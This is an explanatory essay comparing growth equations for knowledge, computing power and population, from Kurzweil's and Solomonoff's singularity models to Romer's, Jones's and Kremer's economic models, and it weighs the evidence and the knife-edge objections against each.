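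Kurzweil's other argument came from networks. He said, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that it is hard to justify in theory a rate of increase equal to knowledge raised to a power above one. But he thought a logarithmic factor was reasonable. When the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, though not twice as valuable. If the value to each of n users is proportional to log n, the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, had proposed n². Applying the same idea to knowledge, the 2005 appendix arrives at

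dW/dt = W + W log W,

which is the rule with 1 + log W from Moravec's 2003 note, so growth is double exponential. (The solution printed in the appendix, exp(e^t), belongs to the equation without the first W.)

Kurzweil's observation about the Internet counts against Metcalfe's rule, but it doesn't show that value per user grows as log n. A value per user of √n would also less than double when n doubles, and it would make the whole network worth n^1.5, which gives a singularity. Even careful measurement would not easily distinguish a logarithm from a small power of n. As a network grows from a million users to a billion, log n and n^0.06 both rise by a factor of about 1.5. If value per user grew as n^0.06, the total would be n^1.06, and a growth equation with that exponent still reaches infinity in finite time. It is also unclear why pieces of knowledge should be worth as much to one another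 as Internet users are. That depends on how new ideas draw on combinations of old ones.

The decisive reason was probably simpler. The appendix says that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and that the trends match a double exponential. But finite resources count against both curves, since Kurzweil's fitted formula has a thousand dollars buying more than 10^80 calculations per second, about one for every atom in the observable universe, in the 2120s. Kurzweil expected physical limits to become an issue within a couple of centuries.

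### Two curves through the same century

Moravec answered in the exchange that past data can't distinguish the cases. He had already remarked in his 1999 note that the singular curve might look like an exponential for a while.

A hyperbola can be drawn through the values that Kurzweil's double-exponential formula for computing per dollar gives for 1900, 1950 and 2000. Over that century, computing per dollar rises about 250-trillion-fold, yet the two curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.8. Two computers on sale in the same year can easily differ by that much. The hyperbola corresponds to a growth equation with an exponent of about 1.04, and it becomes infinite in 2039. In that year the double exponential reaches about 10^22 calculations per second for a thousand dollars, and it remains finite at every later date.

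If Kurzweil's selection of machines is fair, the twentieth-century record supports acceleration. It can't show which accelerating curve is right, so we have to choose between the curves based on the mechanism behind the growth.

### A research community that buys machines

Solomonoff's 1985 model spells out a mechanism in more detail. It has two quantities: C, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x, the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If people spend money on artificial researchers at a constant rate R, then

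dC/dt = R x.

The price of computing falls faster when more researchers work on it:

d(log x)/dt = a C.

With only the original human community, C stays at 1 and x doubles every four years, so a = log(2)/4, or about 0.173.

To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = a C x. Since Rx is dC/dt, this means that R dx/dt = a C dC/dt. Integrating both sides from the start gives

R(x − 1) = a(C² − 1)/2,

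and putting this value of Rx into the first equation gives

dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R.

The square of C produces a singularity for any positive R. With no spending, C stays at 1 and Moore's law continues as before.

The blow-up integral gives the dates. When R = 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

| R | Years to infinity, recomputed | Years as Solomonoff printed them |
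|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

Sandberg repeats the printed figures, which are all about a tenth of a year too high. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years, because the price of computing falls tenfold every 13 years even without help from machines. A small budget therefore soon buys as much as a large one did.

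Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He estimated that matching the whole community would take ten thousand such machines, which would cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and the model reaches infinity 11 years later. In an afterthought, he wrote that the brain estimate might be three to ten times too low, but that the community estimate was probably too high by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas human scientists communicate mostly through speech.

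One year before the singularity, the equation puts C at only about 11.5. C reaches 100 about six weeks before the end, when the price of computing would be halving every two weeks. Nobody could build a factory nearly that fast, let alone design one. Solomonoff's claim that growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely within those 11 years therefore relies on the part of the curve where the equations are least believable. He recognised that the weak point was the assumption that prices would keep falling, which had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, there was only faith based on past performance.

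Solomonoff remained confident about the broader idea. In a 2003 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that the cost of computing halved about every 18 months, and that the move toward the singularity begins when AI plays a significant part in shortening that time. He added that he would be much surprised if the singularity took as long as 20 years. That period ended in 2023 without a singularity. The missed date is evidence against his view of how soon machines would do useful research, but it is a weak test of the equation, which measures time from the point when they can.

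The equation rests on the same strong assumption that Moravec made, that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research, however many halvings have gone before. Suppose instead that the price gets steadily harder to reduce, so that x rises only as a power p of K, the total research done so far. Then dK/dt = C and dC/dt = R K^p, and combining the equations as before shows that, once K is large, dK/dt is proportional to K^((p+1)/2). This exponent is above one only if p is. With a constant budget, the model therefore has a singularity if doubling total research more than doubles the computing power that a dollar buys. If that computing power exactly doubles, the research community grows exponentially, and if it less than doubles, growth is slower still.

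## Why do economists usually keep the exponent on knowledge at or below one?

Solomonoff's equation for the price of computing is the same as dx/dt = a C x, so progress in his model depends both on how many researchers there are and on how far the technology has already come. Economists use a more flexible version of this product, which they call the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^φ.

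S is research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers or the money spent on research, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that effort is.

The exponent φ combines two opposite effects of existing knowledge. A chemist today can build on earlier chemists' work, which raises φ. But earlier chemists also made the easiest discoveries, which lowers φ, an effect economists call "fishing out". If the two effects cancel, φ is zero, and a researcher adds the same amount each year however much people already know. If fishing out is stronger, φ is negative.

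The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. When several firms race for the same patent, most of their effort adds nothing new, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. If λ = 0.5 and A barely changes in the meantime, a hundred people working for one year produce 10 units of new knowledge, while ten people working for ten years produce about 32.

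Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge,

g = δ S^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ.

If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth, so β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The table shows how much research effort has to change each time A doubles to keep the growth rate the same.

| φ | β | Effort needed if λ = 1 | Effort needed if λ = 0.5 |
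|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | × 4 | × 16 |
| 0 | 1 | × 2 | × 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 2 |
| 1 | 0 | the same | the same |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.5 |

When effort is constant, δS^λ is constant too, and the equation is the power law with exponent φ. Any φ above one then produces a singularity, even if no researchers are added. With φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, A becomes infinite after 100 years. If λ = 1 and effort also grows by 1% a year, A becomes infinite after 69 years.

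### Constant growth from rising effort

Paul Romer's 1990 model, which did much to start the modern literature, sets both exponents to one, so the growth rate of knowledge is δS. Romer held the population and its skills fixed, so S settles at a constant level and A grows exponentially. He chose the exponent of one on A largely for convenience, and saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were running out.

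If research effort S grows at a rate of n a year, the growth rate of knowledge itself grows exponentially, at λn a year. Knowledge A then follows the same double exponential that Kurzweil obtained from a growing budget for computing.

Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this prediction. Jones's 2004 survey *Growth and Ideas* reports that the number of scientists and engineers in research in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. But income per person in the United States has stayed close to a trend of 1.8% growth a year since 1870, and growth was a little slower after 1970 than in the 1950s and 1960s.

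Romer's equation predicts much faster growth than this record shows. Suppose that income per person is proportional to A and that growth was 2% in 1950. With φ = λ = 1 and an eightfold rise in effort, growth should have reached 16% by 1993, and Americans should have become about eighteen times richer. Their income actually rose by a factor of about 2.3. Even with heavy duplication (λ = 0.5), growth should have reached 5.7%.

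Two other early models, one by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt and one by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, have the same problem in a less obvious form. In these models a researcher produces a constant number of ideas, but each idea improves a product by a fixed percentage. The absolute size of an idea therefore grows with A, which amounts to setting φ = 1.

Jones's remedy was to set φ below one. The long-run result follows from the formula for g. If S grows at n a year, the numerator δS^λ grows at λn, while the denominator A^β grows at βg. The growth rate g therefore changes at the proportional rate

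λn − βg.

If g is low, the numerator grows faster and g rises. If g is high, the denominator grows faster and g falls. Either way, g settles at

g = λn/β.

With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and effort growing by 1% a year, the equation gives constant long-run knowledge growth of 2% a year. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate would fall from 2% to 1% over the next century and keep falling. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research and often written r, is the percentage growth in A that comes from each percentage point of growth in effort.

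The two versions also differ in what government policy can achieve. If a subsidy permanently doubles research effort, growth in Romer's equation with λ = 1 doubles and stays at the higher rate. In the example with φ = 0.5, growth doubles at first but gradually returns to 2%, leaving A four times as high as it would have been without the subsidy. Jones calls a permanent effect of more research on the growth rate a strong "scale effect", and an effect only on the level of income a weak one.

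Setting φ slightly below one barely changes the failed prediction. Jones remarks that nothing in the evidence necessarily rules out φ = 0.95, and that such an economy could not differ much from one with φ = 1. With λ = 1, growth would have reached 14% by 1993 if φ were 0.95, compared with 16% if φ were 1. To keep growth at 2% with φ = 0.95, λ would have to be about 0.02, so that eight times as many researchers with the same stock of knowledge produced only 4% more. Duplication on that scale is hard to believe. The post-war figures therefore suggest that φ is well below one, but estimating it takes further evidence because steady growth only constrains the ratio of λ to β.

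Alwyn Young, Howitt and others proposed another way to reconcile the figures with φ = 1. In their models, a growing research force spreads over a growing range of products. If the number of products rises in exact proportion to population, the number of researchers per product stays constant, and so does growth. A research subsidy can then still raise growth permanently. But as Jones points out, this requires a second exact condition in addition to φ = 1. Growth accelerates as before if the number of products rises more slowly than population, and the subsidy loses its permanent effect on growth if it rises faster.

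### Infinite output in two hundred years

Economists also have a theoretical objection to exponents above one. The best-known statement of it is in Solow's *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). He was writing about capital in the broad sense used by some growth theorists, which covered everything an economy can accumulate, including skills and sometimes knowledge. These theorists made output proportional to capital, so that reinvesting a constant share of output gave steady growth.

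Solow asked what happens if returns are slightly better than that. Let output be K^(1+h), where K is capital and h is small. If people reinvest a share s of output,

dK/dt = s K^(1+h).

He chose h = 0.05, so that 20% more capital produces a little over 21% more output, a difference he thought might be too small to detect. If a country like Germany or France reinvests a tenth of its output (s = 0.1) and has a capital stock about as large as one year's output, its output becomes infinite after about 1/(sh) = 200 years.

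Solow's date is so close because his figures imply that capital starts out growing by 10% a year, much faster than either country has managed for long. If growth starts at 2%, the same h gives a date 1,000 years away. But his argument doesn't depend on the date being close. He expected some readers to reply that infinity might be a million years off, when nobody will care. For infinity to be that far off, the exponent would have to be about 1.00001 with his figures, or 1.00005 if growth starts at 2%, and nobody could ever distinguish either number from one.

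Solow was criticizing the assumption that the exponent is exactly one. He did not conclude that it is slightly above one and that disaster or paradise is coming. Robert Lucas, one of the founders of the new growth theory, had already noted that growth in his model would not last if returns were slightly diminishing. Solow added that slightly increasing returns would also destroy the result, in the opposite direction. He wrote that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect returns to fall exactly between the two.

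The same mathematics applies to φ when research effort is constant, and Solow raised a related doubt about models of innovation. More research plausibly produces more innovations per year, but it makes growth permanently faster only if each innovation raises A by a fixed percentage (φ = 1), not if each adds a fixed amount (φ = 0). Solow didn't know which assumption was better, and complained that theorists who simply adopt φ = 1 have assumed their conclusion. He wanted them to look for the answer in case studies and business histories.

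### The knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2005) calls a result a knife-edge if only one value of a key parameter is consistent with stable growth. With constant research effort, φ = 1 is such a value. If φ were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, the probability that it is exactly one would be zero.

The objection is strongest when nobody can explain why the parameter should take the special value. John Q makes this point about a different parameter, the responsiveness of demand for computing to its price. Computing's share of the economy stays constant only if a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by 1%. That looks like a coincidence, but he allows that there may be good reasons for it. A theory that derived φ = 1 from how research works would likewise answer the objection, but the early models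 assumed the exponent.

The time horizon also matters. The next table compares φ = 1 with values slightly below and above it, assuming constant research effort and initial growth of 2% a year.

| φ | Growth rate in year 100 | Year 200 | Year 500 | Year 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.05 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% | 20% |

For the first century, the three equations describe nearly the same economy. An economist who uses φ = 1 to study the next few decades needs it to be only approximately right. Whether φ is exactly 1 matters for claims about whether growth will continue at the same rate forever.

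The same objection applies to Jones's version. Every φ below one gives steady exponential growth, but only if research effort also grows exponentially. That requires effort to follow dS/dt = nS, with an exponent of exactly one on S. If effort starts out growing by 1% a year and the exponent is 1.1, effort becomes infinite after 1,000 years. If the exponent is below one, the growth rates of effort and knowledge both fall toward zero. The economist Jakub Growiec has shown more generally that a growth model cannot produce sustained exponential growth without at least one knife-edge condition.

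The knife-edge objection can't settle the choice between Romer's equation and Jones's, because both need an exponent of exactly one, though in different places. The post-war research figures are a better reason to prefer Jones's. As Ord observed, the objection also assumes that the feedback follows a power law, so that a single exponent determines how the model behaves.

### Running the equations backwards

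Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, tried to narrow the choice by considering the past as well as the future. An equation that gives the future path of A from today's level also gives the path that led up to it. They proposed two conditions for a plausible path. Knowledge must not become infinite at any finite future date. Going back in time, it must approach zero without reaching it at any finite date.

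Start with constant research effort. The first condition excludes φ > 1. The second excludes φ < 1, because knowledge that is growing at g today was zero

1/(βg)

years ago. This is the formula for the time to infinity, turned around. With φ = 0.5 and 2% growth, nobody knew anything 100 years ago. With φ = 0.95, the date is 1,000 years ago. There is also a technical oddity when φ lies between 0 and 1. Once A is zero, the equation lets it stay there for any length of time and then take off for no reason, because f is infinitely steep at that point. Only φ = 1 satisfies both conditions.

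This argument for exponential growth fails as soon as research effort grows. Hakenes and Irmen next let the population, and research effort with it, grow exponentially. With φ = 1, knowledge then stays above some positive level however far back in time we go, even though the population shrinks toward zero. In their words, "knowledge was around before man". If λ = 1, effort grows by 1% a year and A is growing by 2% a year today, A was never below 13.5% of its present level.

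With φ < 1, the past that the model implies depends on today's growth rate. If growth is above Jones's long-run rate, λn/β, knowledge was zero at some finite date. If growth is below that rate, knowledge always stayed above some positive level. Only growth at exactly the long-run rate implies that knowledge was positive at every past date and gets arbitrarily close to zero as we look further back. For example, again with λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and effort growing by 1% a year, the long-run rate is 2%. If growth today is 2.1%, knowledge started from zero about 300 years ago. If it is 1.9%, knowledge was never below a quarter of a percent of its present level. A version in which population responds to income has a similar problem.

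Hakenes and Irmen concluded that standard equations nearly always give implausible results for the past or the future, and that finding the right equation may be hard. They did not claim to have shown that φ is one.

However, the test has a weakness, which shows even in the case that passes it. With constant effort and φ = 1, knowledge that grows 2% a year now must always have grown at that rate. It would then have been about two billionths of its current level a thousand years ago, and would have risen about 3,000-fold between 1300 and 1700. Income per person in Britain no more than roughly doubled over those four centuries. The equation passes the test because knowledge goes to zero in the right way, even though its implied values are far from the historical record.

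Extrapolating exponential population growth backwards causes the same kind of error. If the population had always grown by 1% a year to reach today's eight billion, there would have been only one person about 2,300 years ago, when in fact well over a hundred million people were alive. Since the population equation is already wrong at that point, we can learn little from what the knowledge equation implies about earlier times.

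The second condition is also questionable in itself. Human discovery could have begun on a definite date, since people have not existed forever. Setting φ = 0.5 gives an absurd result only because it puts that date 100 years ago.

Still, Hakenes and Irmen fairly complained that economists usually treat today's level of knowledge as a historical given. Doing so implicitly assumes that a different rule applied until just before the model starts, and economists who assume this should say what changed. Hakenes and Irmen (2007) took up that question in *Long-Run Growth and the Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, starting from a break in income growth around the Industrial Revolution and building on Mokyr's account of it. If the rule changed then, it is hard to insist that a single equation must hold for all time.

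### Does an infinity disqualify a model?

The first of the two conditions, that knowledge must never become infinite, has much wider support and has also shaped which models economists publish. Sandberg observes that economists usually seem to choose equations that rule out explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic, and gives an earlier model by Hakenes and Irmen as an example. Models with φ > 1 are therefore rare partly because economists have avoided writing them, so their rarity should not count as separate evidence about research.

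Sandberg answers the objection by saying that a simple model doesn't have to hold forever. It leaves out many things, some of which may become important as the singularity approaches and prevent it. The model could still describe growth accurately until then. Ord compares this with ordinary exponential growth, which often turns out to be only the early part of an S-shaped curve but is still accepted as a model of that part.

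A model with φ = 1 also makes impossible predictions if it runs for long enough. At 2% growth a year, A rises by a factor of 10^80 in about 9,200 years. If A measures output from a given number of workers, that is no more believable than infinity. When φ is above one, the problem is hard to ignore because the model reaches infinity on a specific date, and it often arises sooner. But with an exponent of 1.05 and initial growth of 2% a year, that date is 1,000 years away, and it would be strange to reject the model's forecast for the next fifty years because of what it predicts then.

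In a 2001 paper that Sandberg quotes, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette agreed that singularities do not occur in reality, but argued that a singularity in a model points to an abrupt change of regime, much like the phase transition when water boils. This is a bolder claim than Solomonoff's view, which Ord also finds in physics, that a singularity only shows that the equations break down.

If the equation implies infinity on a certain date, it must stop being accurate before then, but it doesn't follow that anything dramatic happens near that date. Suppose A starts at 1 and follows a hyperbola that begins with 2% growth and becomes infinite in year 50, but some bottleneck prevents growth from ever exceeding 10% a year. A follows the hyperbola until year 40, when it reaches 5, and grows exponentially from then on. In year 50 it is about 14, and nothing abrupt happens. To predict an abrupt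 change, one would need to know what stops the acceleration, which the equation doesn't specify.

The same gap limits Sandberg's defence. Restricting a model to a finite range answers the objection that it is absurd, but where the range ends then needs independent support. Otherwise, the same defence would work for almost any curve. Models with φ > 1 also predict that growth accelerates when research effort is constant, which fits badly with decades in which effort rose eightfold and growth did not accelerate.

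That evidence is about φ, though, and φ is not always the exponent that decides whether a model reaches infinity. Solomonoff's equation has φ = 1 and still blows up, because his research community grows as computing gets cheaper. As Ord notes, economists often restrict the power of A to one or less and then let another factor in the equation, such as labour, rise with A. If λ = 1, φ = 0.75 and research effort is proportional to √A, then

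dA/dt ∝ A^0.75 × A^0.5 = A^1.25.

The overall exponent is 1.25, so knowledge becomes infinite in finite time even though ideas are getting harder to find.

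## How does a growing population turn diminishing returns into a blow-up?

Before there were professional researchers, the number of people who might find a better method depended largely on the size of the population, which in turn depended on how much food existing methods produced. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this feedback loop and compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. In his model, research effort S is the population itself, so S rises whenever A does.

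### More food, more people, more ideas

Suppose the amount of land never changes and output is

Y = A P^s,

where P is population and s is now labour's share of output. Land receives the rest, 1 − s. If s is 2/3, twice as many farmers on the same fields produce only 1.59 times as much, so each farmer has about a fifth less. Income per person is

y = A/P^(1−s).

Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. This "subsistence" level need not be close to starvation. It is simply the income at which births balance deaths. In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts at once, so income never leaves that level. Population must then rise with technology:

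P ∝ A^(1/(1−s)).

With s = 2/3, the power is 3. If people learn to grow twice as much food with the same land and labour, the population rises eightfold before crowding cancels the gain in income per person.

This fits the broad outline of history before the 19th century. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) starts from the observation that living standards rose very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew enormously. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tests the Malthusian step more formally by comparing countries, but the population figures behind such comparisons are poor, as Kremer's critics have pointed out.

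The last step is from people to ideas. Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are. Because ideas are nonrival, twice as many people produce twice as much new technology for everyone. In the simplest case, λ and φ are both one, and technology grows at the rate δP. Population grows 1/(1−s) times as fast:

(dP/dt)/P = δP/(1−s).

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population. If one billion people increase by 0.5% a year, two billion increase by 1% and four billion by 2%. This is the power law with an exponent of 2. The time left before population becomes infinite is one divided by the current growth rate, which gives 200, 100 and 50 years in these three cases.

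P has to include everyone who can learn from everyone else, even if ideas take centuries to spread. The model does not imply that populous countries are richer or more inventive than small ones. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use other countries' inventions.

### How hard can ideas get?

The simplest case sets φ to one, which the post-war research figures make hard to believe. For other values, research effort contributes P^λ, which is proportional to A^(λ/(1−s)), so the overall exponent on A is

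φ + λ/(1−s).

Take s = 2/3, λ = 1 and φ = −1. Ideas then get harder to find, with each doubling of A halving what one person adds in a year. If the population were fixed, each doubling would cut the growth rate of A to a quarter. But each doubling also multiplies the population by eight, so the growth rate doubles instead (8 × 1/4 = 2). Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite in finite time. The formula gives the same answer, because −1 + 3 = 2.

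The next table keeps s = 2/3 and λ = 1 and varies φ.

| φ | Growth rate of A when A doubles, fixed population | The same, when population follows A | Overall exponent | Path when population follows A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays the same | × 8 | 4 | blow-up |
| 0 | × 1/2 | × 4 | 3 | blow-up |
| −1 | × 1/4 | × 2 | 2 | blow-up |
| −2 | × 1/8 | stays the same | 1 | exponential |
| −3 | × 1/16 | × 1/2 | 0 | straight line |

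Each extra farmer adds less food than the one before, and each extra idea makes the next one harder to find. Despite these two sources of diminishing returns, the loop as a whole has increasing returns, so a value of φ far below one is not enough to conclude that growth must slow down.

When φ is below one, the condition for a blow-up simplifies to

λ/β > 1 − s.

A blow-up requires the returns to research, λ/β, to exceed land's share of output. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of that share, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually get less than half of the crop and even very poor economies produce more than food. If people also accumulate capital as output grows, land's share might be only a tenth, and the returns to research would need to exceed only 0.1. But then doubling A would eventually support about a thousand times as many people, which seems implausible.

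These values of φ also depend on how A enters production. Sandberg restates Kremer's model with technology multiplying labour instead of output, so that Y = (AP)^s. Doubling A then raises population only fourfold if s = 2/3, and with φ = −1 the overall exponent is exactly one. The two versions describe the same economy but measure A on different scales, so an estimate of φ from one can't be used directly in the other.

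Population data alone can't separate λ from φ. Population growth is proportional to P raised to the power λ − (1−φ)(1−s), and many combinations of λ and φ make that power equal to one. For example, φ = 4 and λ = 0 could do so, even though people would then play no part in research. Kremer rules this out because technology roughly doubled after the war, which would then have raised its growth rate eightfold. If he instead requires the equations to give 2% technology growth when population grows by 1% a year, as in the modern period, he gets φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. Because this λ is above one, each person in a larger population would have to be a more productive inventor, contrary to the usual assumption that duplicated work makes each person less productive.

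### A million years of population figures

Kremer first tested whether population growth has been proportional to population, using 37 intervals from one million BC to 1990. The table shows some of these intervals. In the simplest model, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
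| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | −0.1% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.82% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.4% |

A straight line fitted to all 37 points has a slope of 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people. It passes almost exactly through the origin and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth. When Kremer let the power of P vary, he got estimates from 0.9 to 1.4, though he warned that the estimates were imprecise.

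The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because growth was so close to zero for most of the period that any line through the origin has only a small absolute error there, even if it is wrong by a large factor. A population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, growing at 0.52% per billion people, would reach only about 5 million by AD 1, while Kremer's figure for that year is 170 million. A single hyperbola with the modern slope therefore misses nearly all of the growth between the beginnings of farming and the Roman Empire. Kremer's better argument is that average growth rose from under 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and AD 1, and to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. This supports the claim that growth accelerated, but not that it was strictly proportional to population.

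Even that depends on whether the population figures are reliable, and most of them come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls the atlas's numbers before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones gave 35% of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred a low world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted.

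Kremer had partly anticipated this. If the compilers smoothed their figures toward steady exponential growth, they would have hidden an acceleration rather than created one. Random errors would also work against his finding, because an estimate that is too low makes the next interval's growth look too fast. But Guinnane shows that the errors aren't random. The compilers rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, and often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Kremer found a similar relationship in three other sets of estimates, but this adds little support, because McEvedy and Jones deliberately kept their world totals close to earlier ones.

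Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He also found that, with a key parameter estimated from newer data, the model may no longer give hyperbolic growth. In the equations above, this would happen if the returns to research were below land's share.

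In a reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that what matters is whether the power of P is above zero, not whether it equals one. He is right mathematically, since any positive power produces a singularity. But the ancient data are still a problem. The figures since about 1500 show clear acceleration, while the earlier ones are too unreliable to distinguish a continuous rise from a few separate jumps.

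### Regions separated by the sea

World totals also don't show whether larger populations cause faster progress. To test this, Kremer needed groups of people who could not copy one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded land bridges, leaving almost no contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most potential inventors and should have advanced fastest.

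The technological ranking in 1500 matches this exactly. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia. Tasmania ranked fourth, as its people lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island ranked last, as its last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after losing contact. If population made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this order would be one in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

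Kremer also calculated population densities from the model, choosing δ to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania but predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. It also puts the Old World far too close to a singularity. To match the Old World's density of 4.85 people per square kilometre, the model needs population growth of 3.35% a year per billion people, over six times the slope in the first test. The Old World would then have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity about 73 years later, whereas the world's population actually grew by 0.25% a year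 over the next century. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, such as differences in land quality and slow diffusion within regions, and admits that his simple research equation may be wrong.

So the real evidence is the ranking, which has five cases. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, counts it in favour of increasing returns. But larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates, which could have produced the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention.

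Some archaeologists doubt that the effect exists. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise a related family of models, in which a group's size determines how well it can invent and maintain skills. Leiden University's summary of their work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), reports that the Tasmanian record conflicts with those models and that there are no data from which to infer that population size directly affects the rate of innovation. This is a serious objection to using Tasmania as a prime example, though missing data can't show that there is no effect.

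In the basic equations, A can only rise, but Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Kremer notes that with such losses a small enough population could stagnate or die out, but he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

### Why the loop broke

Income stays at subsistence only if population grows 1/(1−s) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if s = 2/3. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, population has to grow by 0.3%. When it improves by 2%, population would have to grow by 6%, and people can't have children that quickly. Kremer's fuller model therefore makes population growth depend on income, up to a maximum. As technology accelerates, population falls behind and people get richer.

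If φ is at most one, this maximum is enough to prevent a singularity, because population can grow no faster than exponentially and A no faster than a double exponential.

A variant by Andrey Korotayev, which Sandberg describes, shows why the maximum matters. Population grows toward a carrying capacity, bA, that rises with technology:

dP/dt = a(bA − P)P, dA/dt = cPA.

Population takes time to adjust in this model, but the model still has a finite-time singularity. Population settles at a fixed fraction of the carrying capacity, a/(a + c), and from then on dP/dt = cP². The blow-up is possible because a small population grows at a rate close to abA, which increases without limit as technology improves. If the first equation is instead dP/dt = m(1 − P/(bA))P, with a fixed maximum rate m, there is still a carrying capacity but no blow-up.

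The actual break was larger. Above a certain income, people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including more education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children. Demographers call this move to smaller families the demographic transition, and Davidson dates its start in developed countries to around 1880. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the population. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, so the break did not reach every country at once.

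Now that population grows independently of output, the exponent on A in the research equation is just φ. Suppose φ = −1 and λ = 1, as in the earlier example, and let A start at 1 and initially grow by 1% a year.

| Population | A in year 50 | A in year 100 | Growth rate of A in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows technology (s = 2/3) | 2.00 | infinite | infinite |
| grows by 1% a year | 1.52 | 2.11 | 0.61% |
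| is constant | 1.41 | 1.73 | 0.33% |
| shrinks by 1% a year | 1.34 | 1.50 | 0.16% |

The research equation is the same in every row. In the second row, growth eventually settles at 0.5% a year, Jones's long-run rate of λn/β. In the last row, A never passes 1.73, however long people keep working.

Income per person grows more slowly than A when population is rising, because more people share the same land. In the long run it grows at

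(λ/β − (1 − s))n.

Income growth is positive only if λ/β exceeds 1 − s, the same condition that produces a blow-up when population follows technology. Returns to research that once would have caused a blow-up now produce steady income growth, as long as population keeps growing. With Kremer's values of φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5, population growth of 1% a year gives income growth of about 1.7%.

Davidson argues that the lack of acceleration since about 1900 is not evidence against Kremer's loop, because the loop applies only while extra output leads to extra people. Birth rates support this explanation independently of the growth figures, since they fell while incomes rose, which is the opposite of what the Malthusian step requires. Francis Heylighen, whom Sandberg cites, is more optimistic about this change. He suggests that parents with fewer children invest more in each, so that progress depends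 more on knowledge and less on population size. That could compensate for slower population growth, but restoring the blow-up would require a new input that grows with output as population once did, such as machines that can do research.

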